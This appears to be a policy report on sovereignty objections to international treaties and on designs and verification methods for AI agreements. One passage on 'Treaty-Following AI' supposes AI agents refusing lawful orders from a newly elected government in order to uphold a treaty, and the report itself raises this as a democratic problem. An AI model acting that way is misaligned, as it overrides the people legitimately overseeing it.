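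Private ownership is a larger difficulty for AI than it was in Utah. Hercules made its rocket motors for the American government, which had agreed to scrap the missiles. AI developers sell to millions of customers and compete with one another, so their fears would resemble those of the biotechnology companies Mahley was protecting. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) adds that organizations like the UN are often ill-suited to having companies participate directly, and often opposed to it. More than a year before the September 2026 appeals, it also found no political appetite for an AI agency as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

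AI also changes faster than missiles did. A missile's range stays roughly the same after it enters service, whereas developers keep getting more capability from the same chips. Baruch foresaw a version of this problem when he said that the line between dangerous and safe activities was "not hard and fast". He wanted it under constant review, which would have meant changing the rules after countries had joined. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but nobody has identified a point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Rivals may therefore find it harder to agree on how much capability is enough.

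How easily inspectors could detect a violation depends on where the rules set the limit. They could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by its dimensions, but they could not tell from the outside of a data center whether it broke the rules. If the rules covered only the largest sites, inspectors could at least list and visit them all. Covering clusters as small as those in Scher and colleagues' draft would bring in universities and ordinary businesses, and the task would be closer to inspecting Mahley's tens of thousands of laboratories.

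## US refusals of courts, climate and health treaties

The influence of sovereignty arguments is hard to isolate in arms control because military secrets are nearly always at stake too. American politicians have made the same arguments against treaties on collective security, climate, war crimes, disability and health. Voting records and official statements from those cases help show whether sovereignty or other interests decided each outcome.

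### The League of Nations

The League of Nations, which President Woodrow Wilson negotiated in Paris in 1919, asked its members to defend one another against attack. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader in the Senate, proposed 14 reservations to the treaty rather than opposing it outright. He first spent two weeks reading it aloud, sometimes to an empty committee room, and held six weeks of hearings, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

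The text, in Lodge's *The Senate and the League of Nations* (1919), left it to Congress to decide whether to send troops. The United States alone would determine which questions were domestic and whether it had met its obligations before leaving the League. If it accepted a League plan to limit arms, it could still exceed the limit when at war or threatened with invasion. A cap on AI training with the same exception would stop binding the United States in a war or under threat of invasion, when its rivals would most want the cap to hold.

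On November 18, the Senate voted 56 to 36 against a broader reservation that would have kept from the League any question affecting American "honor and interest", as Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 110* records. Wilson wrote the same day that Lodge's version meant "nullification" of the treaty and asked his supporters to vote against it. Lodge's version failed 39 to 55 on November 19, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, and the treaty without reservations failed 38 to 53. In March 1920, a version with reservations won 49 votes to 35, as Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles* reports, seven votes short of two-thirds.

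Senator William Borah of Idaho said no reservation could meet his objections. He argued that once an American delegate had joined a League decision, Congress would keep only "the bare technical right to refuse" and would not dare to use it. Kratsios's warning about dialogue that drifts toward governance is a modern version of this argument. Borah seems to have been sincere, but he had too few allies to defeat the treaty and told the Senate he expected it to pass with reservations. The treaty failed because Democrats loyal to Wilson also voted against the version with reservations. In 1945 the Senate approved the UN Charter, which gives the United States a veto in the Security Council, by 89 votes to 2.

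### The Bricker Amendment

John Bricker, a Republican senator from Ohio, wanted to amend the Constitution so that no treaty or executive agreement could override citizens' rights, or alter domestic law without an act of Congress. When he introduced a new version in January 1953, 63 senators cosponsored it.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the Bricker Amendment* describes several motives for the amendment. *Missouri v. Holland* had suggested that a treaty could enlarge federal power, and many Republicans resented the agreement President Franklin Roosevelt made with Stalin at Yalta without Senate approval. Some supporters also feared that new human rights treaties would force the United States to end racial segregation.

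President Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, opposed the amendment, and the Senate's Democratic leader, Lyndon Johnson, organized its defeat. On February 26, 1954, senators voted 50 to 42 against restoring most of Bricker's text. A milder substitute then received 60 votes to 31, one short of two-thirds.

The Supreme Court later gave Bricker's supporters part of what they wanted. *Reid v. Covert* confirmed that treaties cannot override constitutional rights, and *Medellín v. Texas* limited what some treaties can do in American courts. Their legal concern was therefore reasonable, though some held it for a bad reason.

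### Climate policy and the Kyoto Protocol

On July 25, 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican, on the climate agreement that governments were to negotiate in Kyoto that December. *S. Res. 98* (1997) stated that the United States should not sign an agreement that required new emission limits for rich countries unless developing countries also accepted scheduled limits in the same period. It also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

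The resolution does not mention sovereignty. It names China, India, Mexico, Brazil and South Korea among the countries exempt from new commitments, and says emissions from developing countries could overtake those of rich countries by 2015. Its 65 sponsors included liberal Democrats such as Barbara Mikulski and Richard Durbin. The resolution was not binding, but President Clinton never sent the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001 on the same two grounds.

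An agreement that limited American AI developers but exempted Chinese ones would invite the same response. Even senators who don't object to the UN could vote against it.

### The International Criminal Court

The sovereignty objection was much more concrete for the International Criminal Court, because the court can try citizens of a country that never joined if they commit crimes in a member country. Governments adopted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with the United States voting against. Clinton signed it on December 31, 2000, but advised his successor not to send it to the Senate until American concerns were met. On May 6, 2002, *Letter to UN Secretary General Kofi Annan* (Bolton, 2002) announced that the United States did not intend to join.

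In *American Foreign Policy and the International Criminal Court*, Grossman (2002), then under secretary of state, gave the official reasons for rejecting the court. He said that the prosecutor answered to nobody outside the court, and that the court could take over the Security Council's power to decide what counted as aggression. The court also claimed authority over Americans whose elected representatives had not agreed to the treaty, which he called a threat to American sovereignty. He feared that politically motivated cases would discourage the use of force and complicate work with allies. The United States had unusually strong practical reasons to object because it had forces in close to 100 countries at any given time.

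Grossman conceded that a country may try foreigners for crimes on its own territory. The court's defenders argue that member countries merely delegate this power to it. But delegation matters, because a defendant's government can negotiate with another government in ways it can't with an independent prosecutor.

In the American Servicemembers' Protection Act of 2002, Congress barred American courts and agencies from cooperating with the International Criminal Court. It also let the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans the court detained. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Congress allowed the court's investigators, with the attorney general's agreement, to work in the United States on cases against foreigners over that war.

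The United States supported the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which the Security Council created. It objected to the International Criminal Court mainly because the court could try Americans and Washington could not stop it. The United States would presumably object in the same way if other countries made an AI agreement and claimed authority over American developers.

### The disability convention

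The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities would have transferred very little power. It set up a committee to read governments' reports and make recommendations. Its drafters had drawn on the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. According to the Congressional Record's *Proceedings and Debates of the 112th Congress, Second Session* (2012), the proposed resolution of approval stated that existing American law "fulfills or exceeds" the convention's obligations and that nobody could enforce the convention directly in American courts.

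The Senate nevertheless rejected it on December 4, 2012. Voteview's *112th Congress > Senate > Vote 454* gives the result as 61 to 38, five votes short of approval. According to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 219*, all 38 votes against it came from Republicans, and eight Republicans voted for it.

Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma said that "unelected" UN officials could interfere with parents who taught their disabled children at home. Senator John Kerry, managing the debate for the Democrats, asked Mike Lee of Utah when powerless recommendations had ever threatened an American. Lee answered that treaties can influence customary international law, which can in turn influence American judges, but he admitted he could not prove where this would happen. He also asked why the Senate should ratify a treaty that changed nothing. Kerry replied that membership would help American diplomats press other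 countries to raise their standards, which would benefit disabled Americans abroad.

Forty conservative groups sent senators a letter opposing the convention. Their best example was the chemical weapons case against Carol Anne Bond, whose conviction the Supreme Court had not yet overturned.

Another reason for the defeat was timing. In September, 36 Republican senators pledged not to vote for any treaty in the session between the November election and the new Congress, according to the Press Herald. That was enough to block any treaty if they kept their word. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the Foreign Relations Committee approved the convention again in July 2014 and it did not get a second floor vote. After the 2012 vote, Lee praised the Senate for "preserving our sovereignty", as quoted in KSL's *Sen. Mike Lee criticized for opposing U.N. disability treaty*.

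### Health rules and the World Health Organization

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) can amend them, and an amendment binds each country that does not reject it by a deadline. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. rejected the 2024 amendments on July 18, 2025, one day before the deadline.

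Their statement, published by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), defends a "national sovereign right to make health policy". They objected to vague terms, digital health documents and China's influence over the WHO. HHS's press release from the same day, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), went further, claiming that the WHO would be able to order global lockdowns. The Standard's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms* reports that the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that it has no such power. He was right, because the WHO can only recommend such measures. C-Fam's *U.S. Rejects International Health Regulations Championed by Biden, With Italy and Israel* reports that Italy and Israel also rejected the amendments.

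The rejection procedure let the United States refuse new rules without withdrawing from the regulations. The same kind of opt-out would protect a country like Kenya in an AI agreement, though members might end up following different versions of a safety rule.

The United States left the WHO on January 22, 2026. In a joint statement that day, HHS and the State Department blamed the organization's failures during the COVID-19 pandemic, its bureaucracy and the influence of hostile countries. They promised to work directly with other governments instead. They complained of the WHO's "constraints" but did not mention sovereignty. The WHO disputed the withdrawal and said the United States owed it money. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country paid its dues.

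### The order to leave 66 organizations

On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to withdraw from 35 organizations outside the UN and 31 within it. For the UN bodies, this meant ending participation and funding as far as the law allowed, according to the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says many of them promote "global governance" and "globalist agendas", but also cites cost and poor results. Cost and poor results must explain some of the choices, since the list includes bodies unlikely to threaten American independence, such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group.

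The order does not mention AI, though several of the organizations work on it:

- The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments, has issued joint statements on AI and human rights.
- UN University studies AI governance, and the UN Conference on Trade and Development made AI the subject of its 2025 technology report.
- The UN System Chief Executives Board adopted principles in 2022 for the UN's own use of AI.
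- The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs hosts the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and campaigners discuss AI.
- The International Law Commission's work on non-binding agreements could affect how governments read AI declarations.

None of them can regulate an American developer. The list does not include the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards. It also omits UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, because the administration had already announced in July 2025 that the US would leave at the end of 2026. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is not binding.

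The list includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, even though it only assesses research. A month later the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI. Evidently, this administration may not support an international body even if that body only gives advice.

### The treaty the Senate accepted

The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer in March 1988 by 83 votes to 0. The protocol gave other countries more power over the United States than the disability convention would have. If members can't reach consensus, they can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds even the countries that voted against it.

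The Montreal Protocol had other attractive terms. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply but did not exempt them permanently. It also required members to restrict trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage. A strict reading of the Byrd-Hagel resolution might have ruled out even a ten-year delay like this one, because the resolution demanded limits for all countries in the same period.

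Support at home was just as important. The United States had banned most aerosol uses of the chemicals in 1978. DuPont, the largest producer, began supporting international limits in 1986 and was developing substitutes it could sell. Government analysts expected the benefits, mainly fewer skin cancers, to far exceed the costs. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable corporate support and would have affected almost every use of energy.

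In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve the Kigali Amendment, which extends the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons. Senators had first voted 96 to 0 for a statement that China should no longer count as a developing country, which showed that they were still united on equal treatment of China 25 years after the Byrd-Hagel resolution.

AI developers meet some of these conditions. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have asked for common standards, and a US-China agreement could apply the same rules to both countries. But DuPont had other chemicals to sell, while a company barred from training larger models has no obvious substitute. There is also no estimate of the harm an agreement would prevent that is as solid as the forecasts of skin cancer were.

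### Conviction, interests and Senate rules

In *The Paradox of U.S. Human Rights Policy* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argued that the United States gains little from human rights treaties because it is a powerful country with a stable democracy. He also pointed to a well-organized conservative minority that opposes the treaties and to Senate rules that let this minority block them. His explanation does not depend on a special American attachment to sovereignty.

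The other view is that the constitutional concern is sincere. Ramsey explains in an essay for the Heritage Foundation that the framers made treaties harder to pass than statutes because Congress can repeal a bad statute, while a bad treaty still binds the country abroad. They also thought the United States should keep its promises strictly, which was a reason to make few of them. A senator who believes this could reject a harmless treaty without having a hidden motive. But James Wilson, a delegate from Pennsylvania, objected in 1787 that the two-thirds rule would let a minority control the majority, and this minority control is part of Moravcsik's explanation.

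| Case | Result | Outside power over the United States | Other interests involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | 49–35 in 1920, seven votes short | Considerable, though the reservations removed much of it | Wilson's feud with Lodge; party rivalry |
| Bricker Amendment | 60–31 in 1954, one vote short | None; it would have limited treaties | Segregation; resentment of Yalta |
| Kyoto | 95–0 for conditions in 1997 | Binding emission limits | Jobs, energy costs and competition |
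| Criminal court | Renounced in 2002 | Trials of Americans without US consent | Freedom to use force abroad |
| Disability convention | 61–38 in 2012, five votes short | Recommendations only | Home schooling; the pledge on timing |
| Health amendments | Rejected in 2025 | Some binding duties, but no power to order lockdowns | Anger over COVID-19; rivalry with China |
| Montreal Protocol | 83–0 in 1988 | Majority votes that can tighten limits | Support from industry; large health benefits |

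The disability vote fits Moravcsik's account best, since a clear majority supported the convention but 38 senators blocked it. The two-thirds rule can also defeat the sovereignty side, as it did in the Bricker vote. His account fits less well with Kyoto, where the vote was unanimous, and with the recent withdrawals, which the president ordered without a Senate vote.

The constitutional explanation best fits the criminal court, whose power over Americans troubled presidents of both parties. It fits the Montreal Protocol least well, because senators who feared majority votes abroad on principle should have opposed it. Costs at home predict these results much better than the degree of outside control does. Borah, and probably Lee, sincerely objected on grounds of sovereignty, but neither could have blocked a treaty without colleagues who had other reasons too.

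An AI agreement with the 61 Senate votes that the disability convention received could still pass as a congressional-executive agreement. Opponents who share Ramsey's reading of the Constitution would say that this evades the framers' safeguard.

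## Agreements that leave rules and enforcement with national governments

Several designs for AI agreements would avoid most of the delegation that American senators have resisted. Governments would agree on which dangers to prevent, and each would license its own developers, punish its own violators and answer to its own voters. No international official could halt a training run. The designs differ in how they would keep national laws aligned. They might rely on trust between regulators, access to markets, a series of optional treaties, or a condition written into the laws themselves.

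### National licenses that other countries accept

Under mutual recognition, governments agree on a short list of minimum safety standards, such as testing whether every large model can help people develop biological weapons. Each country's legislature writes the standards into law, and a national regulator licenses the developers in its territory. The other governments accept those licenses without repeating the tests, but can stop accepting them if they lose confidence in the regulator.

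National laws could reach the minimum gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes three phases: risk assessments before large training runs, then tighter security at the companies, then usage reports and data center audits.

Existing laws and bills overlap enough to produce a short list of shared risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that all the American bills it compared cover cyberattacks, serious crimes committed with little human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A shared minimum would therefore probably look like the American list, and the EU would regulate the rest alone.

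The laws differ much more in how they work than in what they address. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions but diverge in nearly everything else. Seventeen define general-purpose AI, and only the EU and South Korea attach a numerical threshold to the definition. South Korean regulators could probably interpret an EU license, but they would struggle with one from a country that governs AI through its bank supervisors.

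California's 2025 law on frontier AI raises a similar difficulty. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a flexible framework whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices. This flexibility makes the law easier for companies to accept, but a foreign regulator would have to study each company's practices to know what compliance means.

Regulators also need some experience working together. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether their accreditation bodies belong to an international recognition arrangement and whether their authorities have cooperated on AI investigations since 2024.

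Aviation shows the main weakness of mutual recognition. For decades, foreign regulators largely accepted the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of Boeing aircraft, including the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, China grounded the plane on March 11, 2019, two days before the United States did. Foreign governments had kept the power to withdraw recognition, but they used it only after relying on a flawed approval. With AI, withdrawal might come too late to matter, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

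### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an international organization that would judge how well each country regulates AI. It would work like this:

1. The organization drafts minimum standards with national regulators.
2. Each country writes them into law. In the authors' example, a country would license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train large models, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
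3. Auditors check whether the law meets the standards and whether the regulator enforces it, and the organization grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified countries refuse AI products from uncertified ones, and may also refuse to sell them chips.

Trager and colleagues took the idea from aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments oversee their airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, lists countries with weak controls. Seventy-six percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The increase is good evidence that countries will change their laws to keep access to markets, but much weaker evidence that money laundering fell, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge is hard to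 measure.

Certification would meet the objection to foreign inspectors fairly well. The organization's auditors would examine a government's regulator, and only that regulator would need to see a developer's code. A small country could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf, but would impose any penalties itself. Setting the standards might still reveal some secrets. For example, a threshold based on computation has to fall as training methods improve, so the officials who adjust it would need to know how efficient the best methods have become.

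The design leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. It would also give foreign officials the power to decide whether a legislature had done its job. Kratsios would presumably object to that even if the officials never entered an American data center.

### When trade rules coerce outsiders

Trager and colleagues suggest strengthening the system by requiring every certified country to enact the trade restrictions. Enforcement would then happen by default, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change the rules. But the requirement would also put more pressure on countries that stay out. If Kenya stayed out, it would risk losing its chip suppliers, as it would under the draft by Scher and colleagues. It would also risk losing the foreign customers for its software.

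The proposed import ban also goes well beyond refusing unsafe products. It would cover any goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, so it could block a shirt because its maker used a model from that country to plan deliveries. The ban would be much easier to defend if it covered only AI models from uncertified countries and services that run on them.

Trade law offers a precedent. In 1989 Congress barred shrimp from countries that Washington had not certified as protecting sea turtles. Four Asian governments challenged the law at the World Trade Organization. In 1998 its appeals body accepted the law's purpose but ruled against the United States, partly for demanding essentially the same program that American shrimpers followed. After American officials began accepting different programs that worked about as well, the United States won a second case in 2001. An AI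 certificate should also depend on results, so that Kenya could meet the standard without copying a European or American statute.

Trager and colleagues think the trade limits they propose would probably be lawful under WTO rules if they reduced the risk and no milder measure would do. This is more reassuring for members of the agreement than for countries outside it, because a government that loses a WTO case can leave it unresolved by appealing. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments.

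The pressure would also fall unevenly. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax on large multinationals that each country would enact itself. Countries that adopted it could collect extra tax from foreign groups whose home governments taxed them too lightly. American politicians called this an attack on US sovereignty and threatened to retaliate, and in January 2026 the other countries agreed to exempt American-based groups from the main charges. No small country could have obtained that exemption. If the United States refused AI certification, members would probably find a reason to keep buying American models, but they would not make the same exception for Kenya.

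Trager and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that one key market's exit could lead others to leave, resulting in a weaker agreement or none. Certification enforced by trade is therefore least reliable against the countries that matter most for frontier AI. Members could make it fairer to countries without frontier developers by giving them seats on the board, free help with compliance and several years' notice before any restriction begins.

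### Framework conventions and optional protocols

A framework convention splits a treaty into stages. Governments first join a general agreement that sets goals and schedules meetings. They then negotiate protocols with specific duties, and each protocol binds only the countries that ratify it. Under an AI convention, a country could join a protocol on incident reports without joining one on training limits. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examined this model for AI because few earlier proposals had considered what kind of treaty to use. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, proposes a convention with supporting protocols.

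The ozone treaties are the most successful example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to little beyond research and cooperation, and governments added the Montreal Protocol two years later. The same structure has worked less well for climate policy. The United States joined the 1992 framework convention on climate change but never ratified its Kyoto Protocol. Because the structure was designed to require each country's consent, the protocol's limits did not apply to the United States, then the largest emitter.

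Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that AI moves too fast for governments to do research first and accept limits later, as they did for ozone. He would start with a cap on training and decide later when to relax it. That is more cautious, but it gives up the main attraction of a framework convention for a wary government, which is that joining requires almost nothing of it.

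### Laws that wait for each other

Governments could also coordinate without a treaty if each legislature passed its own law that would take effect only once named countries had passed equivalent laws. The United States used this method in its 1891 copyright law, which protected foreign authors only after the president proclaimed that their country protected Americans on similar terms. Britain and France qualified that year. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that worked similarly, because Congress had set the rule and the president only decided whether the condition was met.

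Many of the people who would have to accept limits on AI already tie their position to what others do. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on September 8, 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." China's state broadcaster insisted, in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, that any rules must be equally effective against American companies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had both said earlier in the year that they would support slowing down if others did, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. These statements don't commit anyone to act while everyone waits. A contingent law would turn one into an offer that another government could accept by passing its own law.

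Recent American bills come close to this approach without adopting it. The data center bill would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that lack AI safety laws, which amounts to certification by a single government. The later bill to ban superintelligence would direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Neither bill would make American restrictions depend on other countries acting first.

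Suppose Britain, Canada and Japan want developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations to their national regulator a month before it starts. Each law has to be conditional on the other two parliaments having passed theirs. If it instead required the other two laws to be in force, none would ever take effect. Japan votes last, and all three laws take effect on the same day. The regulators agree informally to exchange summaries. In the first year, developers carry out ten runs above that threshold, five in Britain, three in Japan and two in Canada, and report all of them.

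A new Canadian government then repeals its law. The repeal breaks no treaty, and it is what Canadian voters chose. Developers no longer report the two Canadian runs. British developers also move two of their own runs to rented servers in Canada, so the regulators now hear about only six of the ten.

The effect of Canada's exit depends on whether the British and Japanese laws lapse when a partner leaves, which is set by a clause that few legislators would have noticed. If the laws lapse, reporting ends everywhere. If they continue, Britain and Japan can close part of the gap by requiring a report on any model sold in their markets, wherever the developer trained it. Suppose this recovers three of the four missing reports, because the fourth developer keeps its model in-house to automate research. Regulators would then have nine reports out of ten, but the three recovered ones would arrive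 when the models go on sale, long after the training that regulators wanted to know about in advance. Canadian companies would also be following a foreign version of a rule that their own parliament had repealed.

### A US-China agreement that others can join

The two leading AI powers could agree on equal limits, enact them at home and let other countries join later. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 worked much like this. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, then opened it to all other countries. They created no inspectorate, and each government enforced the ban on itself. More than 100 countries joined, but France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

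For AI, Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path toward their much stricter treaty. The US and Chinese governments would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power grids. They would later exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other before major training runs. These steps need no international agency and go well beyond the incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026.

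A shared pause would be harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause with inspections, and estimates how long each country would have to react if the other secretly resumed. In the paper's main comparison, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Equal computing power makes a deal look fair to China but gives the United States less warning, so Washington has a reason to keep restricting chips during the talks.

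Countries that joined later would have to accept limits they had not written. The Partial Test Ban Treaty gave only its three founders a veto over amendments. India has objected to similar inequality in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than half a century. Letting countries opt out of later changes, as the International Health Regulations do, would help, but the founders might then hesitate to admit a country with many AI chips.

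*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments keep such promises by building their AI agents to obey orders except those that would breach a chosen treaty. No foreign official would need to instruct the agents, but other parties would need evidence that the agents worked this way. The design also raises a democratic problem, because the agents might refuse an order from a newly elected government that wanted to break the treaty. The government could replace the software, but then the promise would be no firmer than one made without such agents.

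### What consent clauses cost

Any of the treaty designs can include clauses that let a government limit its commitment, but each such clause gives the other members less to rely on.

Under general treaty law, reservations are usually reciprocal, so if China exempted military data centers, the United States could claim the same exemption against China. This is fair, but the two exemptions together could leave the most worrying projects outside the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans reservations for roughly this reason.

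A sunset date requires a government to decide again whether to keep the agreement. Finke recommends an initial five years, with a possible two-year extension if the parties cannot agree on when to relax the limits. An expiry date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent. But developers who expect the limits to end can spend the final year preparing, and would then all start racing at the same time.

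Withdrawal clauses involve a similar trade-off. Short notice protects a government that wants to leave but gives everyone else little time to respond. Finke proposes four months' notice, while Scher and colleagues want twelve. Finke reasons that a country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to compete, since the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, and that members should be able to leave before such a rival overtakes them. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI.

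Where a treaty allows withdrawal only after "extraordinary events", each government decides for itself what qualifies. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defenses. By contrast, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons keeps a member bound if it is in an armed conflict when its withdrawal notice expires, which is nearly the reverse of the wartime exception Lodge wanted for the League of Nations.

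Requiring members' consent to every new obligation protects them from unexpected ones, but it also lets them do very little. Under the Paris Agreement, countries set their own climate targets. New targets were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted theirs by September, as Finke notes.

National security exceptions probably weaken agreements on frontier AI more than any other clause, because governments regard the whole technology as a security matter. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions to limit the effectiveness of the Council of Europe's AI treaty. A narrower exception could cover only classified work at listed sites and require a government to tell the others when it used the exception, so that they would at least know how much of the agreement still applied.

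### How the designs answer the objections

The column on populist distrust is the least certain because pollsters have rarely asked about designs this specific. Someone like Bannon, who wants strict rules made in Washington, might accept a contingent law that leaves every decision there. He would be less likely to accept the certification proposal, which relies on foreign auditors and had two Microsoft employees among its twelve authors.

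| Design | Voter accountability | Foreign control | Unequal treatment | Fit with the US Constitution | Populist distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National licenses with mutual recognition | Good at home, but voters also depend on foreign regulators | Very little | Favors countries whose regulators others already trust | Good; needs an ordinary statute | Moderate |
| Certification of countries | Legislatures decide, but under threat of lost trade | Auditors judge governments, not companies | Severe for small outsiders | Good if Congress adopts each standard itself | High |
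| Framework convention with optional protocols | Good; each protocol needs separate approval | Little, unless a protocol adds it | Depends on the protocol | Good, though each binding step needs its own legal basis | Fairly high, because it resembles UN climate policy |
| Contingent national laws | Strongest; any legislature can repeal its own law | None, apart from pressure through market rules | Low among adopters | Good; Congress sets the condition | Lowest |
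| US-China agreement open to others | Good for the founders, weaker for later members | Depends on how the two check each other | High for later members unless they can reject changes | Training limits need a statute | Mixed; some want a deal with Xi, others a quarantine first |

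## Verification that limits foreign access

Two governments can each enforce an AI limit at home without taking orders from an international body, but each still needs to know whether the other is complying. Letting foreign officials into data centers is the most direct way to check, and the one that governments worried about sovereignty like least. Engineers have therefore been working on methods that require fewer visitors and expose less data. Early tests of several methods in 2026 gave encouraging results for large declared data centers, but the methods offered little help in detecting hidden ones.

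### What a government needs to check

Partners in an agreement need to know where large clusters of AI chips are, what they are running, and whether that work stays within the agreed limits. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), computing power is easier to check than most aspects of AI because officials can measure it and only a few companies have enough of it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into four questions. Did the declared work produce the declared models and outputs? Do the models have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test? Does the declared work account for everything a known data center does? Does anyone have a hidden data center, or a scattered collection of chips that could do the same job?

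They proposed six largely independent layers of evidence to answer these questions:

- security features inside AI chips, which can log what a chip does
- network taps, devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, combined with checks on declared work
- whistleblower programs for staff
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence gathering

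Any one of the six layers, if complete, could verify compliance alone, so a government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. But until researchers solve a long list of problems, a determined government could probably get around the three technical layers. The other three are closer to ready, though their value depends on how loyal a violator's staff are and how well they lie.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now, but chips that securely report their own location need more development. This is a problem for anti-globalists, because a government that refuses inspectors may have to wait years for an agreement it can trust. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would have continuous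 physical access at first, and better chips would later reduce the number of visits.

| Method | What it reveals, and to whom | Cheating it can catch | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | Buildings, cooling and power lines, to the government watching | Large undeclared data centers | In use |
| Chip sales records | Buyers and quantities, to whoever reads the records | Chips missing from declared sites | Usable, but smugglers evade them |
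| Host government reports | What the agreement requires, to the other members | Contradictions with other evidence | Usable |
| Power sensors | Patterns of activity, to the monitoring side | Undeclared training at a known site | Small tests and simulations |
| Network taps | Traffic volumes or fingerprints, to the monitoring side | Work missing from the operator's records | Prototypes |
| Chip-based reporting | Location or activity, to whoever controls the reporting system | Moved chips and undeclared work | Partly available, but not secure against a state |
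| Re-running samples | Ideally, only whether the results match | False records | Pilots under way |
| Managed-access inspection | Equipment and layout, to visiting officials | Wrong chip counts and tampering | Usable, but not continuous |

### Satellites, sales and declarations

"National technical means" are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites, that work without entering another country's territory. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring tools, and an AI agreement could include the same promise. Satellites can't show what the chips inside a data center are doing, so Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers of verification.

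Sales records can help find chips that satellites miss. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips using visible data centers and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. The records show who bought a chip but not always where it went. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, since 2024 over suspected diversion of chips to China. Customer lists are also commercially sensitive, and Chinese officials would presumably want the United States to rely on more than American companies' accounts of who has the chips.

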